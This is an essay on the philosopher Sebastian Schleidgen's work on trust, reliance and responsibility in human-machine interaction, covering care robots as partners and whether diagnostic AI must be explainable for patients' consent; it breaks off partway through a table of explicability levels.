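# Sebastian Schleidgen on trust and responsibility in interaction with intelligent machines

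## Schleidgen's work and the concepts it uses

Sebastian Schleidgen, born in 1980, is a German philosopher who writes on the ethics of medicine and technology. Some of his work concerns human–machine interaction, which is what happens between people and the computers, robots and other devices that respond to them. For example, radiologists read scans using software that marks suspicious areas, and engineers build robots to keep old people company. Philosophers ask whether a person can trust such machines or only use them, and who is responsible for the harm when a person and a machine together get something wrong. Schleidgen has touched on both questions, usually with co-authors, but he has not written a full-length study of either.

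### Career and writings

According to his *Curriculum Vitae*, Schleidgen studied philosophy and sociology at Konstanz, entered a doctoral programme in bioethics at Tübingen in 2007, spent some months at Harvard as a fellow, and joined a Munich project on individualised health care in 2011. A library record, IxTheo's *Schleidgen, Sebastian*, lists him at a college of philosophy and theology in Vallendar in 2018. He then moved to the FernUniversität in Hagen, a distance-learning university, and was at its Institute of Philosophy in April 2024, according to a list of staff photographs (FernUniversität in Hagen, 2024).

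At Hagen, Schleidgen worked with Orsolya Friedrich, a philosopher of medicine, on a project funded by the German Research Foundation's Emmy Noether programme for early-career group leaders. The group studied what is new about interaction between people and machines in medicine, and how it affects individuals and society. According to FernUniversität in Hagen's *Human-Machine Interaction*, the group considered the changing doctor-patient relationship, as well as technologies so intimate that patient and device might almost fuse. It gave special attention to AI.

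Most of Schleidgen's published work is on other subjects. PhilPeople, a directory of philosophers, lists articles on personalised medicine, editing the human germline, and how applied ethicists get from principles to recommendations. It also lists a 2018 interview study on the role and responsibility of doctors and researchers in systems medicine. Clinicians in that field depend on colleagues who prepare large bodies of data for them, so the study concerns responsibility divided among people rather than between people and machines.

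Three texts by Schleidgen bear on trust in machines and responsibility for what people do with them. In *Joint Interaction and Mutual Understanding in Social Robotics* (2022), Schleidgen and Friedrich ask whether a robot can be a partner in a shared task. In *The concept of “interaction” in debates on human–machine interaction* (2023), they and three co-authors, S. Gerlek, G. Assadi and J. Seifert, sort the meanings that different disciplines give the word "interaction". Only the third text, *Trust Through Explanation?* (2023), is about trust. It is the abstract of a conference talk, about two pages long without its references, in which Schleidgen asks whether diagnostic software must be explainable if patients are to have a good relationship with their doctors. He states what he will argue in the talk but outlines his reasons only very briefly.

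He has since continued to write about medical AI. Friedrich and Schleidgen (2024), in *The Ethical Implications of Using AI in Medicine*, introduced seven articles by other people. In August 2026 Schleidgen and Friedrich (2026) published an invited review of the ethical principles and legal frameworks that apply to AI in medicine, including liability. According to TUM's *Publications* (2021), a running list from the Technical University of Munich, he also co-wrote a 2025 article on the value judgements doctors make when they decide that a treatment is indicated. The body of work remains small, and the two papers that argue at length are joint work. Schleidgen's work contains ideas relevant to trust and responsibility but not a theory of either, and a reader has to take some of the concepts from other sources.

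### Trust and reliance

The first of these concepts, the distinction between trusting someone and merely relying on them, comes from the philosopher Annette Baier's 1986 article "Trust and Antitrust". Suppose a woman has to catch an early train. She counts on her car to start and on her brother to drive, as he promised. If the battery is dead, she may be furious, but the car has not wronged her. If her brother stays in bed, he has let her down, and she may fairly ask him why.

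Baier's own example shows that people can rely on a person, as they rely on things, without trusting him. Kant's neighbours, as the story goes, set their day by his punctual habits. If he had overslept, they would have been disappointed but not betrayed, because he had made no commitment to them and they had counted only on his regularity. For Baier, trust begins where one person depends on another's good will. The person who trusts puts something of value within the other's power, leaves the other some discretion in looking after it, and accepts the risk of ill will without expecting it.

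Reliance is counting on something to behave as expected, without holding it answerable if it does not. Trust, in the demanding sense, is counting on someone we have moral expectations of, who can therefore betray us. A patient relies on a blood-pressure monitor and may trust the doctor who reads it.

Whether anyone can trust a machine in this sense is disputed. Georg Starke and Marcello Ienca, whose article Friedrich and Schleidgen introduce, note that talk of trust in AI looks like a category mistake because it applies to a nonhuman agent a notion that does not fit it. Ordinary speakers do say they trust ropes and bridges, and they are not confused, but this usage does not remove the moral difference between trusting a person and trusting a thing. When a rope snaps, the climber may have a complaint against the manufacturer or the friend who tied the knot, but never against the rope.

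Schleidgen does not define trust. He reports the worry that AI may damage patients' trust in medical care and the hope that explanations would strengthen their trust "in such systems", using the same word for both. In Baier's terms these may be quite different attitudes, because the first is directed at people who can let a patient down and the second at software. Applying her distinction to his abstract is an interpretation, though his subject seems to call for it.

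### Responsibility and the responsibility gap

Trust and responsibility are connected, because trusting someone in the demanding sense means treating them as answerable. But "responsible" is at least as ambiguous as "trust". Suppose a nurse injects a drug from a vial that the manufacturer mislabelled, and the patient falls ill. The nurse caused the harm, in the sense that the patient would have stayed well without the injection. However, if the label looked right and the nurse checked it with ordinary care, the nurse doesn't deserve blame.

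People are morally responsible for what they did if it is right to praise or blame them for it, or to ask them to account for it. This usually requires that they knew, or should have known, what was happening and had some control over it. Legal liability, by contrast, determines who must pay compensation or face a penalty under a country's law. Many legal systems make a manufacturer pay for a defective product even if nobody at the firm was careless. They may also not hold a visitor liable for noticing something odd about the vial and keeping quiet, even if doing so was morally wrong.

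In January 2024, Friedrich and Schleidgen wrote that it was not yet clear whether and how errors in software that learns from data could lead to civil liability or consequences under criminal law. A court or legislature can settle that legal question by decision. The moral question is harder to settle, and Andreas Matthias explains why this might be so in his 2004 paper "The responsibility gap".

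The maker or operator of a machine is ordinarily held responsible for what it does. Matthias argued that this is fair as long as they can predict and control the machine's behavior. A machine that keeps learning in use changes the rules it acts on, so it can cause damage by following a rule that no programmer wrote. Neither the maker nor the operator could have predicted the act, so neither meets the condition for blame. Matthias thought society was unlikely to give up such machines, and so faces cases that the traditional ways of assigning responsibility do not cover.

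A responsibility gap is a case in which a machine contributes to harm and no human seems to have had enough knowledge or control to be blamed fairly. One objection is that the gap may be only apparent, since whoever puts an unpredictable machine to work knows at least that it is unpredictable, and can be answerable for taking that risk. This objection is strongest where the risk was plain and the use optional, and weaker where everyone took reasonable precautions and the machine failed in a way that nobody had reason to look for. Charles Rathkopf and Bert Heinrichs, two more of the contributors whom Friedrich and Schleidgen introduce, discuss something like the second situation. They argue that machine-learning models make "strange errors" unlike those of human experts, and that some of the resulting harms may be nobody's fault. They propose compensating the victims without first establishing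 who was at fault, which would close the legal gap but not the moral one.

### The four-part model of interaction

Much of this presupposes that people and machines do something together. Schleidgen and colleagues examine that assumption in their 2023 paper. They begin with a dictionary definition of interaction as "mutual or reciprocal action or influence". They think this definition is too broad to convey much until one specifies who interacts, how, for what purpose and in what setting. Their model is called SMPC, after subjects, modes, purposes and contexts.

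The authors then take the model through computer science, game theory, sociology, philosophy, psychology and media studies. Four of the usages they find show how far apart the answers lie:

| Usage | Subjects | Mode | Purpose | Context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science, 1950s to 1980s | A user and a computer, on unequal terms | Exchange of data | Solving the user's problem | Mostly technical and mathematical work |
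| Computer science since the late 1980s | People and machines, on more equal terms | Communication and dialogue | Developing and solving problems, changing surroundings | Almost anywhere |
| Game theory | Rational decision-makers | Adopting strategies | The highest reward | The particular decision problem |
| Media studies that focus on messages | Users and media, with the user at the centre | Selecting and controlling content | Communication | Settings in which a medium carries the exchange |

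They also distinguish interaction, which is an event, from two properties of machines. Following the design researchers Lars-Erik Janlert and Erik Stolterman, they use "interactability" for the degree to which a machine is able to interact, and "interactiveness" for its tendency to draw people in. A robot may converse fluently but go unused because nobody wants to talk to it. A machine that draws people in but has little ability to interact is more troubling for a theory of trust, because people may trust it far more than its abilities justify.

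In the part on sociology, the authors write that a robot's interaction with a nursing home resident may turn out differently from the same robot's interaction with a supermarket customer. They give the example in a single sentence, but it is easy to fill in using the model. In the supermarket, a customer asks where the flour is, the robot gives an aisle number, and the interaction ends. Staff are nearby, and a wrong answer wastes a minute. In the nursing home, a resident, perhaps frail and lonely, talks to the robot every day, and it reminds her to take her tablets. She may want conversation while the management wants to save staff time, so the question of purpose already has two answers. She cannot simply leave, and a wrong reminder may make her ill.

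The hardware is identical in both places, so judging the robot alone would miss nearly everything that matters morally. The customer relies on the machine, while the resident may come to feel something closer to trust, whether or not it is appropriate to trust a machine. Schleidgen and colleagues hold that any evaluation of a concrete case should take such differences into account.

They complain that participants in ethical debates use the notion of interaction without spelling it out. This makes it hard to say whether an interaction is taking place, let alone whether it is a good one or what designers should learn from it. Suppose two ethicists disagree about whether the robot interacts with the resident. One follows Luciano Floridi, a philosopher of information, who requires only that an agent and its environment can act upon each other, and who also allows that some artificial agents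 can act as moral agents. The other follows sociologists who require that each party grasp the other's goals and intentions. The first will say yes and the second no, and both may be describing the machine correctly. If they go on to argue about whether it shares responsibility for a wrong reminder, they will still mean different things by "interaction" without noticing it.

The authors do not choose between such usages. A single correct definition seems impossible to them because the disciplines study such different things, so they ask only that people in a given debate make clear which meaning they are using. They are not wholly neutral, however, and warn that concepts modelled on dealings between persons should be applied to machines only with caution, because technical systems often fail to meet the preconditions. They also hope that clarity will prevent normative decisions made on the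 "wrong conceptual basis". It is not obvious what could make a basis wrong if no definition is the correct one. Presumably they mean wrong for the question at hand, as when someone uses the game theorist's notion to decide whether a resident has found a companion.

The model does not cover responsibility, and adding a fifth column for it would not be enough. The model's first question is who interacts, which in the nursing home means the resident and the robot. If the robot names the wrong tablet, the people one would want to question are the engineer who designed the reminder, the manager who bought the machine and the nurse who did or did not check. None of them need have taken part in the interaction, so a complete description in the model's terms could leave out every plausible candidate for blame. One can widen the description to include them, but choosing whom to include then depends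 on a prior view about responsibility.

Some theorists would not accept the first question, "who interacts?", as it stands either. The philosopher Peter-Paul Verbeek holds that people and technologies shape each other through their relation and are not fully formed before it. Karen Barad, a theorist of science, rejects the word "interaction" for a similar reason and speaks of "intra-action". Schleidgen and colleagues present both positions fairly, but they classify them on a grid that starts with the question both positions put in doubt. If Barad is right, it is even harder to say whose act led to a harmful outcome.

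Like the 2023 model, *What ethical AI and robots could mean* (2026) focuses on a machine's interactions with people in a particular setting rather than on the machine's properties. It adds a standard for judging those interactions, based on whether they do harm or support worthwhile collaboration by the norms of the field in which they occur. It does not specify which person is responsible for a bad interaction. Determining that requires knowing, among other things, whether the robot itself could ever be responsible for what it does. Schleidgen has come closest to addressing that question in his 2022 paper with Friedrich on robots as partners.

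## A care robot: can a machine be a partner?

Suppose a nursing home uses a robot to bring residents their medicine. Every morning it rolls into one resident's room, greets her by name, hands her the tablets and asks how she slept. After a few months she saves up news to tell it, and she tells her daughter that she and the robot look after her heart together. Then the manager moves the robot to another floor without telling her, and she feels that it has abandoned her.

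The example is invented, but robots already do parts of this job. *Conventions and research challenges in considering trust with socially assistive robots* (Gul, Turner and Fuentes, 2025) describes Pearl, a robot that reminds older patients about medicines and appointments and uses motion sensors to detect falls.

The resident believes that she and the robot were doing something together, and that it has wronged her. Schleidgen and Friedrich (2022) give reasons to think she is mistaken on both points in *Joint Interaction and Mutual Understanding in Social Robotics*. They discuss social robots, which engineers build to communicate and deal with people in ways people find natural.

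### The argument from mutual understanding

Schleidgen and Friedrich argue by elimination. They ask what it would take for a person and a robot to understand each other, and go through the main answers in turn:

1. People act jointly when they coordinate what they do in order to change something around them. Each must be able to predict the other, and so must grasp enough of the other's intentions, reasons and feelings. Joint interaction, as the authors call it, therefore needs mutual understanding: the resident must understand the robot, and the robot must understand her.
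2. Engineers give robots faces, voices and gestures to make them easier to understand. People respond by ascribing moods and intentions to the machine, and they cooperate with it more willingly. But this is a one-way relation, in which the resident projects her own attitudes onto the robot.
3. On the information-transfer account, which goes back to the mathematician Claude Shannon, communication succeeds when the receiver accurately reproduces the sender's message. Robots can do that. But the account leaves out meaning, so a robot that correctly stores the words "my hip hurts" has communicated with the resident even if it has no grasp of pain. The authors reject this as too thin to be understanding.
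4. The philosopher Emmanuel Levinas held that another person always remains partly beyond our comprehension, and that this difference is why we need to communicate at all. Perhaps, then, people and robots need a quite different model of communication from the human one. The authors find no worked-out version of such a model, so Levinas leaves the question open.
5. According to theory-theory, people understand each other by applying a tacit theory of how mental states arise, affect one another and lead to behaviour. A nurse uses a piece of it when she guesses that a patient is pushing the tablets away out of fear. A robot would need a theory like this, either learned or built in, and it would have to cover desires and emotions as well as beliefs.
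6. According to simulation theory, people put themselves in someone else's place, work out what they would think or feel there, and attribute the result to the other person. A robot would need to be able to simulate the resident's mental states in this way.
7. The philosopher Shaun Gallagher, an interactionist, denies that other minds are always hidden. Much thinking and feeling takes place in speech, gesture and expression, so we can often see another person's fear directly. A robot would have to take part in such encounters with a body and an involvement like ours, and it is an open question whether anyone can build one.
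8. The information-transfer account is thus too thin, and the richer accounts set conditions that nobody has shown robots to meet. So joint interaction between people and robots is not possible, "at least for the time being".

The authors allow that people and robots can still cause events together, such as getting the tablets from the pharmacy to the resident's mouth. But they conclude that it is not legitimate to have moral expectations of robots, and not ethically justified to treat them as moral subjects or moral patients. A moral subject is, roughly, a being that can have duties, and a moral patient is one to whom others owe duties, whether or not it has any itself.

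The authors argue by elimination, but they examine only two of the seven traditions of communication theory they mention, along with theories of mind-reading, so an account they passed over might suit robots better. They also move rather quickly from saying it is questionable whether robots can meet the conditions to saying that joint interaction is impossible. The argument is stronger as a claim about what we are entitled to say, namely that nobody should describe the robot and the resident as partners until someone has shown that the robot understands the resident.

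The claim about projection also needs refining. *Disambiguating Anthropomorphism and Anthropomimesis in Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) distinguishes the human-likeness that users perceive in a robot from the human-likeness that designers build into it. When the resident hears affection in the robot's voice, the resident is responding to a voice that someone chose. In *Mutual Recognition in Human-Robot Interaction*, Brinck and Balkenius (2018) argue that robots designed to appeal to the emotions exploit people's openness, and that users who come to depend on them risk being hurt or becoming depressed. They blame the people behind the design rather than the robots. If they are right, the resident may have a genuine grievance and be mistaken only in directing it at the robot instead of those people.

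Seibt, Vestergaard and Damholdt (2020) argue in *Sociomorphing, Not Anthropomorphizing* that people sometimes respond to social capacities a robot actually has, although these are not human ones. A transport robot that brakes to let the resident pass really is adjusting its movements to hers, and she can notice this without imagining that it is being polite. This weakens the claim that human-like design produces only projection, though a robot that can give way in a corridor may still have no understanding of why she is walking there.

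### Trust without moral expectations

Schleidgen and Friedrich do not draw a conclusion about trust in their paper, but we can infer one. If trusting someone involves having moral expectations of them, and we may not have moral expectations of robots, then it is never fitting to trust a robot, only to rely on it. The resident can rely on the robot to bring the right tablets at eight, and she can trust the nurse who loaded the tray. Her feeling of abandonment is real, but the robot is the wrong target for it, and the manager, who could have warned her, is a better one.

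This inference depends on the demanding sense of trust, which not everyone accepts. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen describes trust as an unquestioning attitude, which we can also take towards objects. In his sense, the resident trusts the robot once she stops checking the tablets, even if she has no moral expectations of it. He also doubts that disappointment and betrayal differ as sharply as the usual distinction between reliance and trust requires. He may be right about how people feel when something they have stopped questioning fails them, but that doesn't settle whether it has betrayed them.

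In *Trust as a Solution to Human Vulnerability*, Kropf (2025) draws on Nguyen to defend a "technical" form of trust in care robots. He distinguishes trusting someone with a particular good from simply trusting them, and thinks the first can make sense with a robot. A bedridden man who trusts a robot to lift him gently makes himself vulnerable to it, but he also gains the chance to get up. Trust can therefore reduce vulnerability as well as create it. Kropf adds that robots do not act out of malice, and that someone other people have treated badly may find a robot easier to accept because it brings back few memories.

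These are good reasons to use a care robot and to rely on one. Kropf goes further, claiming that a person who trusts a robot can hand over responsibility along with the task. In his example, a robot mediates between a person in care and a care worker who keep coming into conflict. The robot has a role in the home, and in that sense it is responsible for keeping the conversation respectful. But he concedes that a robot cannot at present justify its conduct to the people concerned, which puts a technical limit on its responsibility *towards* them. Trust in the demanding sense requires that kind of responsibility. Even if a newer robot generated an explanation for siding with the care worker, the resident would still have to take her complaint to the home.

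Studies of what older people feel towards robots do not settle what they ought to feel, and they are a poor guide to cases like the resident's. Gul and colleagues reviewed research from 2013 to 2024 and found that most of it took place in laboratories and used questionnaires, interviews and surveys. Many participants were healthy older adults without age-related disabilities. The reviewers distinguish performance-based trust, which concerns whether a robot is capable and reliable, from relation-based trust, which means accepting it as a trusted social agent. The first is close to reliance. A frail woman who has talked to the same machine every morning for months may well have developed the second, and we would learn little about that from an hour in a laboratory.

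They also describe an experiment in which participants followed a robot's instructions partly because they were keen to take part in a scientific study and saw the robot as an extension of the researchers. Some of what looks like trust in a machine may therefore be trust in the people behind it, and that trust can be entirely appropriate.

### Degrees of partnership

Johanna Seibt, a philosopher at Aarhus University, rejects the choice between treating a robot as a partner and denying that it is one. In *Robophilosophy*, she argues that sociality comes in degrees and that the parties to a social interaction may bring unequal capacities to it. Seibt thinks the resident really greets the robot, rather than merely pretending to, because greeting someone consists in doing what counts as a greeting. The robot's side is incomplete because it only simulates a greeting. Simulation can be more or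 less complete, from approximating some parts of an action to replicating how it works. A full description of the morning visit would include what each side really does and what it simulates in each part of the visit.

Schleidgen and Friedrich reply that asymmetric sociality would either lower established moral standards to fit what robots can do or lead to double standards for joint interaction. If a robot counts as a companion just because it behaves like one, a care worker who only goes through the motions might start to look good enough too. If we keep demanding more of the care worker, we are using "companion" in two senses.

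Seibt recognises the first danger herself. She writes that we cannot simply relax the requirements for sociality in general, because too many of our other inferences depend on them, so she wants degrees of sociality. In a lecture available on Universität Bielefeld's *Wie viel Sozialität braucht Künstliche Intelligenz*, she also worries that people will start to feel obligations towards machines that simulate emotional connection. She wonders whether people can learn to engage sincerely with a robot and then switch it off, without starting to treat one another the same way.

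Graded standards need not be lowered standards or double standards. A four-year-old who helps her father lay the table is doing something with him, although she understands little of his reasons and may wander off halfway through. He expects less of her than of her mother. This does not lower what he may expect of adults, and it is not an unfair double standard, because she is less able. If this is a case of joint activity to a lesser degree, the reply to Seibt fails as a general objection to degrees of joint activity.

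However, the comparison does little to support the case for the robot. The child already has some sense that she ought to finish what she started, and her father holds her to it partly to strengthen that sense. Seibt wants her framework to cover interactions in which one party cannot act on norms as norms at all, and the child's case gives us no reason to have moral expectations of such a party. One can therefore grant Seibt that the morning visit is social to some degree and still agree with Schleidgen and Friedrich that the robot owes the resident nothing.

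They raise the same moral objection to a more technical proposal, Stephen Butterfill and Ian Apperly's "minimal theory of mind," which holds that an agent can understand others to some extent by tracking what they have perceived and what they have registered (a rudimentary form of belief). If a nurse moves the resident's glasses while the resident is asleep, a robot that tracks what the resident last registered can predict that she will look for them in the old place. Whether a robot can do this is a question of fact, so moral considerations cannot show that it lacks the ability, though they may be a reason not to *call* it partnership.

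Schmidt and Loidolt (2023), in *Interacting with Machines*, offer a vocabulary with degrees that also guards against inflated expectations. They ask whether person and machine share a goal, and whether people have anticipated everything the machine may do:

| Kind of interaction | Shared goal? | Is the machine's behaviour fully anticipated? | Example in the nursing home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination | No | Fully or partly | A cleaning robot keeps its distance from the resident |
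| Collaboration | Yes, set by people | Yes | A robot follows a programmed medicine round |
| Cooperation | Yes, set by people | No | A robot learns for itself when she takes tablets most willingly |
| Social partnership | Possible, but not what defines it | Not what defines it | Two residents look after each other |

Social partnership is defined by the kind of beings involved, who must be conscious, capable of empathy, and able to treat each other as ends and not merely as means. Schmidt and Loidolt think that no existing machine qualifies, however it may appear to the person dealing with it. They accept collaboration and cooperation as joint action in a thin sense and call them weak forms of partnership, which Schleidgen and Friedrich would not. But Schmidt and Loidolt reserve "trust" for social partnership and recommend speaking of a machine's reliability in all other cases. The two pairs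 thus disagree about the word "partner" but largely agree about what we may expect of robots. The word can still cause harm, because a resident who hears the staff call the robot her partner is unlikely to ask which kind of partner they mean.

Cooperation also makes reliance harder to assess. Schmidt and Loidolt imagine a solar-powered rover that keeps to the shade on an unknown planet, which seems absurd. The scientists let it carry on, and months later they discover energy fields that would have drained it on the sunlit route. When they let it continue, they had no settled way to judge whether it was reliable. Schmidt and Loidolt still think "trust" is the wrong word, because the rover has no good will to trust in. That seems right, but it means relying on a learning machine can be a gamble.

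### Moral patients

The claim that robots are not moral patients is less well supported than the claim that we should have no moral expectations of them. Schleidgen and Friedrich hold that speaking of joint interaction with robots implies that they are social agents whom we should treat in certain ways. Even if this is true, it does not follow that we owe nothing to beings that cannot interact jointly with us. A newborn cannot work with a midwife on the basis of mutual understanding, and a sheep cannot grasp a vet's reasons, yet it would be wrong to hurt either for fun.

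People disagree about what makes a being a moral patient, but joint interaction is not part of the main answers. The book chapter *Social Robots and Society* describes some views that depend on how people treat and respond to robots, and others that depend on whether a robot can have the morally relevant properties, or at least imitate or represent them. The capacity to suffer is the obvious candidate. Nothing about the medicine robot suggests that it can suffer, so the conclusion may well be true of it. But Schleidgen and Friedrich would need an argument about feeling to establish that, rather than their argument about understanding.

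If we do not know whether the robot understands the resident, it is prudent not to expect loyalty from it, because a mistake would harm her. But if we did not know whether the robot could suffer, it would be prudent to treat it with some care, because a mistake could then harm the robot.

The claim about moral expectations is more plausible, since it makes little sense to demand something of a being that cannot understand that anyone has a claim on it. But here too the capacity matters, and no joint interaction need take place. A householder can morally expect a burglar to stay out even though the two are not engaged in a shared task.

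### Does the time limit still hold?

Schleidgen and Friedrich published their paper in October 2022, a month before the release of ChatGPT. In 2024 James Strachan and colleagues published "Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans", which compared language models and people on the same psychological tests. GPT-4 recognised false beliefs, indirect requests and misdirection as well as people did, and sometimes better, but it had trouble with faux pas. Far more capable models have appeared since, and engineers can connect them to robots.

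This matters most for theory-theory. If understanding others means having learned a tacit theory of how minds work, a language model that reliably infers what people believe is at least a serious candidate for understanding them. Schleidgen and Friedrich might reply that it only predicts. They write that theory-theory and simulation theory would require "a wide range of complex mental states", but they don't make clear whether a robot must have such states or only recognise them in others. If recognising them is enough, the period they call "for the time being" may already be over on this account. Success in these tests does not show, however, that a robot has desires and fears of its own, if that is what is required.

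Progress on embodiment is harder to judge. *Mutual human-robot understanding for a robot-enhanced society* (2025) sets out a roadmap for people and robots to understand each other through shared embodied cognition. It describes social interaction as a loop in which one party acts on the other, by speech, gesture or touch, and estimates the other's hidden mental state from the response. A robot might hold out the tablets, detect the resident's hesitation, and revise its estimate of whether she is afraid. This account gives the body a role, as Gallagher wants, but it treats her fear as a hidden state that the robot has to estimate. On his view the fear is often visible in her face and hands, so even a robot that followed the roadmap successfully might not meet his condition.

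*Active Inference Modeling of Socially Shared Cognition in Virtual Reality* (January 2026) still described how people and artificial agents can establish shared understanding as "poorly understood", despite remarkable progress in how robots move and imitate. *Predictions and goals modulate use of partner's gaze during joint action* (October 2026) calls humanoid robots "joint action partners", but the experimenters use them because they can program in advance how reliable a robot's gaze is and whether it helps or hinders the shared task. "Partner" here means a well-controlled stimulus, so the label is no evidence that the robots understand anyone.

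So the time limit has become doubtful for theory-theory, while nobody has yet shown that robots meet the conditions of simulation theory or Gallagher's interactionism. Even if robots met all these conditions, it would not automatically follow that we should have moral expectations of them. A skilled fraudster understands his victims very well, but we have moral expectations of him because he is answerable for what he does with that understanding. Suppose the resident's robot learns to detect when she is lonely, and stays longer on those mornings because its maker has set it to increase the time people spend with it. It now predicts her better than some of the staff do, but if she objects to how it uses those predictions, she has to complain to the maker or the home.

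## A diagnostic system: does explanation earn patients' trust?

A hospital patient may never see the software that influences her treatment, whereas the nursing-home resident talked to her robot every morning. Suppose a woman has a cough that will not clear, and her doctor sends her for a chest scan. Software trained on thousands of earlier scans marks a small shadow in her left lung and rates it as probably malignant. The doctor recommends a biopsy, which means putting a needle into the lung. She asks why she should agree to that because of a computer. He cannot explain the rating to her because he does not know how the software arrived at it.

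The software is a medical decision support system that suggests diagnoses, prognoses or treatments to a doctor, who decides. Many such systems use deep learning, in which a program adjusts a vast number of internal values until its outputs fit the examples it learns from. Nobody can tell from those values why one shadow on a scan counts as cancer and another does not, so people call these systems black boxes. A system is explainable if people can understand its workings or its outputs.

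### Two arguments for explainability

In his 2023 talk, Schleidgen examines two common arguments for demanding explainable systems in medicine. The first is that if the systems were explainable, people could understand what causes errors, dangers and unfair results, and could remedy or avoid them. Patients who knew this would trust the systems more, and their relationship with their doctors would benefit. The second is that a good relationship between doctor and patient includes informed consent, which requires a certain amount of information, and doctors can provide that information only if the system is explainable.

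Schleidgen rejects the argument from consent as it stands. He argues that a system need not be explainable to patients, given our basic reasons for using such systems and what it takes to support those reasons. But doctors have to give patients reasons for using the system, and to act as "reason-givers" they need systems that are explainable to them "in a specific sense". He wants the debate to move from what patients understand to what doctors understand, and he leaves aside whether deep-learning systems can be explainable at all.

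He answers the argument from repair with the claim about doctors, which is a little odd because doctors don't repair software. If the system gives shadows too much weight because most of the cancer scans it learned from came from one make of scanner, its engineers have to discover that. The patient only needs good reason to believe that someone is looking for such faults. Ferrario and Loi (2022), in *How Explainability Contributes to Trust in AI*, offer a better link between explanation and trust. They treat trusting something as relying on it without monitoring it, and connect explainability with how much monitoring a medical AI needs in use. But this link also concerns the people who monitor the system, who don't include the woman with the cough.

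The last step of the argument from repair is also doubtful. A patient who hears that engineers have just fixed a serious fault may well become more nervous. Schleidgen and Friedrich also hold that we may not have moral expectations of robots. If this applies to machines generally, good repairs justify only reliance on the software and perhaps trust in the people who maintain it.

### What the doctor could tell her

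The doctor might begin by telling the patient why the hospital uses the software, though Schleidgen does not work through such a conversation. He mentions the hopes that AI will answer some questions faster and better than doctors and will make up for a shortage of staff. The doctor could say whether those hopes have been met in this hospital.

He might then show her the scan. Perhaps he has looked at the marked spot himself and finds its ragged edge worrying. That reason comes from his own training and would count even if nobody had run the software. If he can see nothing wrong there, he has only the software's rating to go on. Finally, he would discuss the biopsy. The needle may make the lung collapse, but waiting three months for another scan may give a cancer time to grow. For this discussion he needs to know medicine and find out what she fears most.

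Very little of this requires him to see how the system works, so a lot depends on the "specific sense" of explainability, which Schleidgen does not define in the abstract. The conference's page for his talk has only the extended abstract, published in May 2023, and he does not seem to have published a full version.

His wording suggests a modest reading, since he says doctors must give reasons "regarding the use of such systems". To do that, a doctor would have to know what the software is for, what it learned from and where it tends to fail. But the doctor could learn all this from a good manual, even if the system were completely opaque. On this reading the demand is for documentation, and "explainable" is a misleading word for it.

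On a more ambitious reading, the doctor must be able to find out why the software gave this shadow this rating. Developers often provide a heat map, which colours the parts of the image that affected the result most. Holm (2023), in *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine*, describes critics' objection that these maps show which places mattered but not why, so the doctor will probably assume that the software responded to whatever he would have noticed. Critics also object that explanations produced after the fact may be plausible rationales with no causal connection to the result. Holm replies that written explanations can accompany the maps, and that simplified models such as the ideal gas law explain things well without being wholly faithful to them. However, scientists have tested the gas law against gases, and Holm accepts that explanations of AI have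 yet to meet that standard.

Gerdes (2024), in *The role of explainability in AI-supported medical decision-making*, proposes a middle option, in which explanations are practical rather than exhaustive and help a doctor and patient decide together in a particular clinical situation. The doctor might learn that the rating depended mainly on the shadow's edge and hardly at all on its size. This kind of explanation seems to suit a reason-giver best, though nothing in Schleidgen's abstract shows that he has it in mind.

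### Is tested accuracy reason enough?

The doctor may not need an explanation of the software. Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, argue that he can be justified in believing its results because a reliable process produced them. They look for evidence of reliability in comparisons of the system's outputs with known solutions and experimental data, checks that results do not depend on quirks of the model, the system's record of success and failure, and expert judgement. They also argue that a program which explains the black box only moves the problem, because that program is opaque too and the doctor needs a reason to believe it.

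How strongly accuracy supports trust depends on which measure of accuracy is used. *Finding Consensus on Trust in AI in Health Care* (Starke, Gille and colleagues, 2025) discusses software that sorts chest X-rays. It reports on normal images by itself and sends possibly abnormal ones to a radiologist. In a test on about 10,000 X-rays from Finland, it flagged 99.8% of the abnormal images (its sensitivity). Its specificity was only 36.4%, so it also flagged nearly two-thirds of the normal ones.

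Suppose 100 of every 1,000 patients are ill. The software would flag practically all of them, along with about 572 of the 900 healthy patients, so only about one flagged patient in seven would be ill. A patient whom it cleared would have an excellent reason to feel reassured, but a flagged patient would have little more than a reason to be examined again. A doctor who offered "it catches 99.8% of cases" as a reason for a biopsy would be saying something true but badly misleading. A doctor who cites the software's accuracy as a reason therefore has to understand the statistics, even without knowing how the software works.

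He also needs figures that apply to his own hospital. Durán and Jongsma point out that the reliability of Watson for Oncology, a system that recommended cancer treatments, differed between a hospital in New York and one in Copenhagen.

Durán and Jongsma are not entirely consistent about transparency. They say that their account does not require it, but later call it "necessary, although not sufficient" for establishing that a black box is reliable. In their *Response to our reviewers*, they list the merits of reliability as an alternative to transparency among their critics' most prominent worries. The best reading is probably that insight into a system, where available, is one more piece of evidence for its reliability, since their defence of opaque systems would fail if such insight were strictly necessary.

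They think a justified belief still leaves open what to do. If software predicts that a premature baby is likely to develop sepsis, one doctor may give antibiotics at once, while another may wait for symptoms because the drugs have side effects. Both may accept the prediction and be putting safety first. So doctors must discuss the options with patients and explain what the recommended treatments would involve, rather than explain the algorithm. This role is close to Schleidgen's reason-giver, except that he also requires the system to be explainable to the doctor.

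Holm thinks this condition must be met wherever doctor and patient are supposed to decide together. He takes an example from Jens Christian Bjerring and Jacob Busch, in which an opaque system recommends that a woman with breast cancer have both breasts removed. Her doctor can tell her that the system is very accurate and what side effects to expect, but not why it ranks this treatment above the others.

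The example is powerful, but part of what the woman lacks is ordinary medical evidence. Her doctor could tell her, without the algorithm, how patients with similar tumours have fared after different operations. The difficulty returns if the system recommends the operation because of something unusual about her that no trial has studied. She might accept the loss of both breasts to avoid an early death but not to reduce a small risk of recurrence. If the doctor does not know which of these benefits the ranking reflects, he cannot help her judge the recommendation by her own values.

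### What consent requires

Ursin, Lindner and colleagues (2023), in *Levels of explicability for medical artificial intelligence*, divide the information that a patient might want into four levels. Applied to the woman with the cough, they look like this:

| Level | Question | What the doctor might tell her |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Did anyone use AI? | Software helped him to read the scan |
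| Intelligibility | How do such systems work in general? | They learn from labelled examples and can pick up biases from them |
| Interpretability | How does this system work? | Which diseases it can detect, whose scans it learned from and how often it is wrong |
| Explainability | Why did it give this result? | Which features of the shadow raised the rating |

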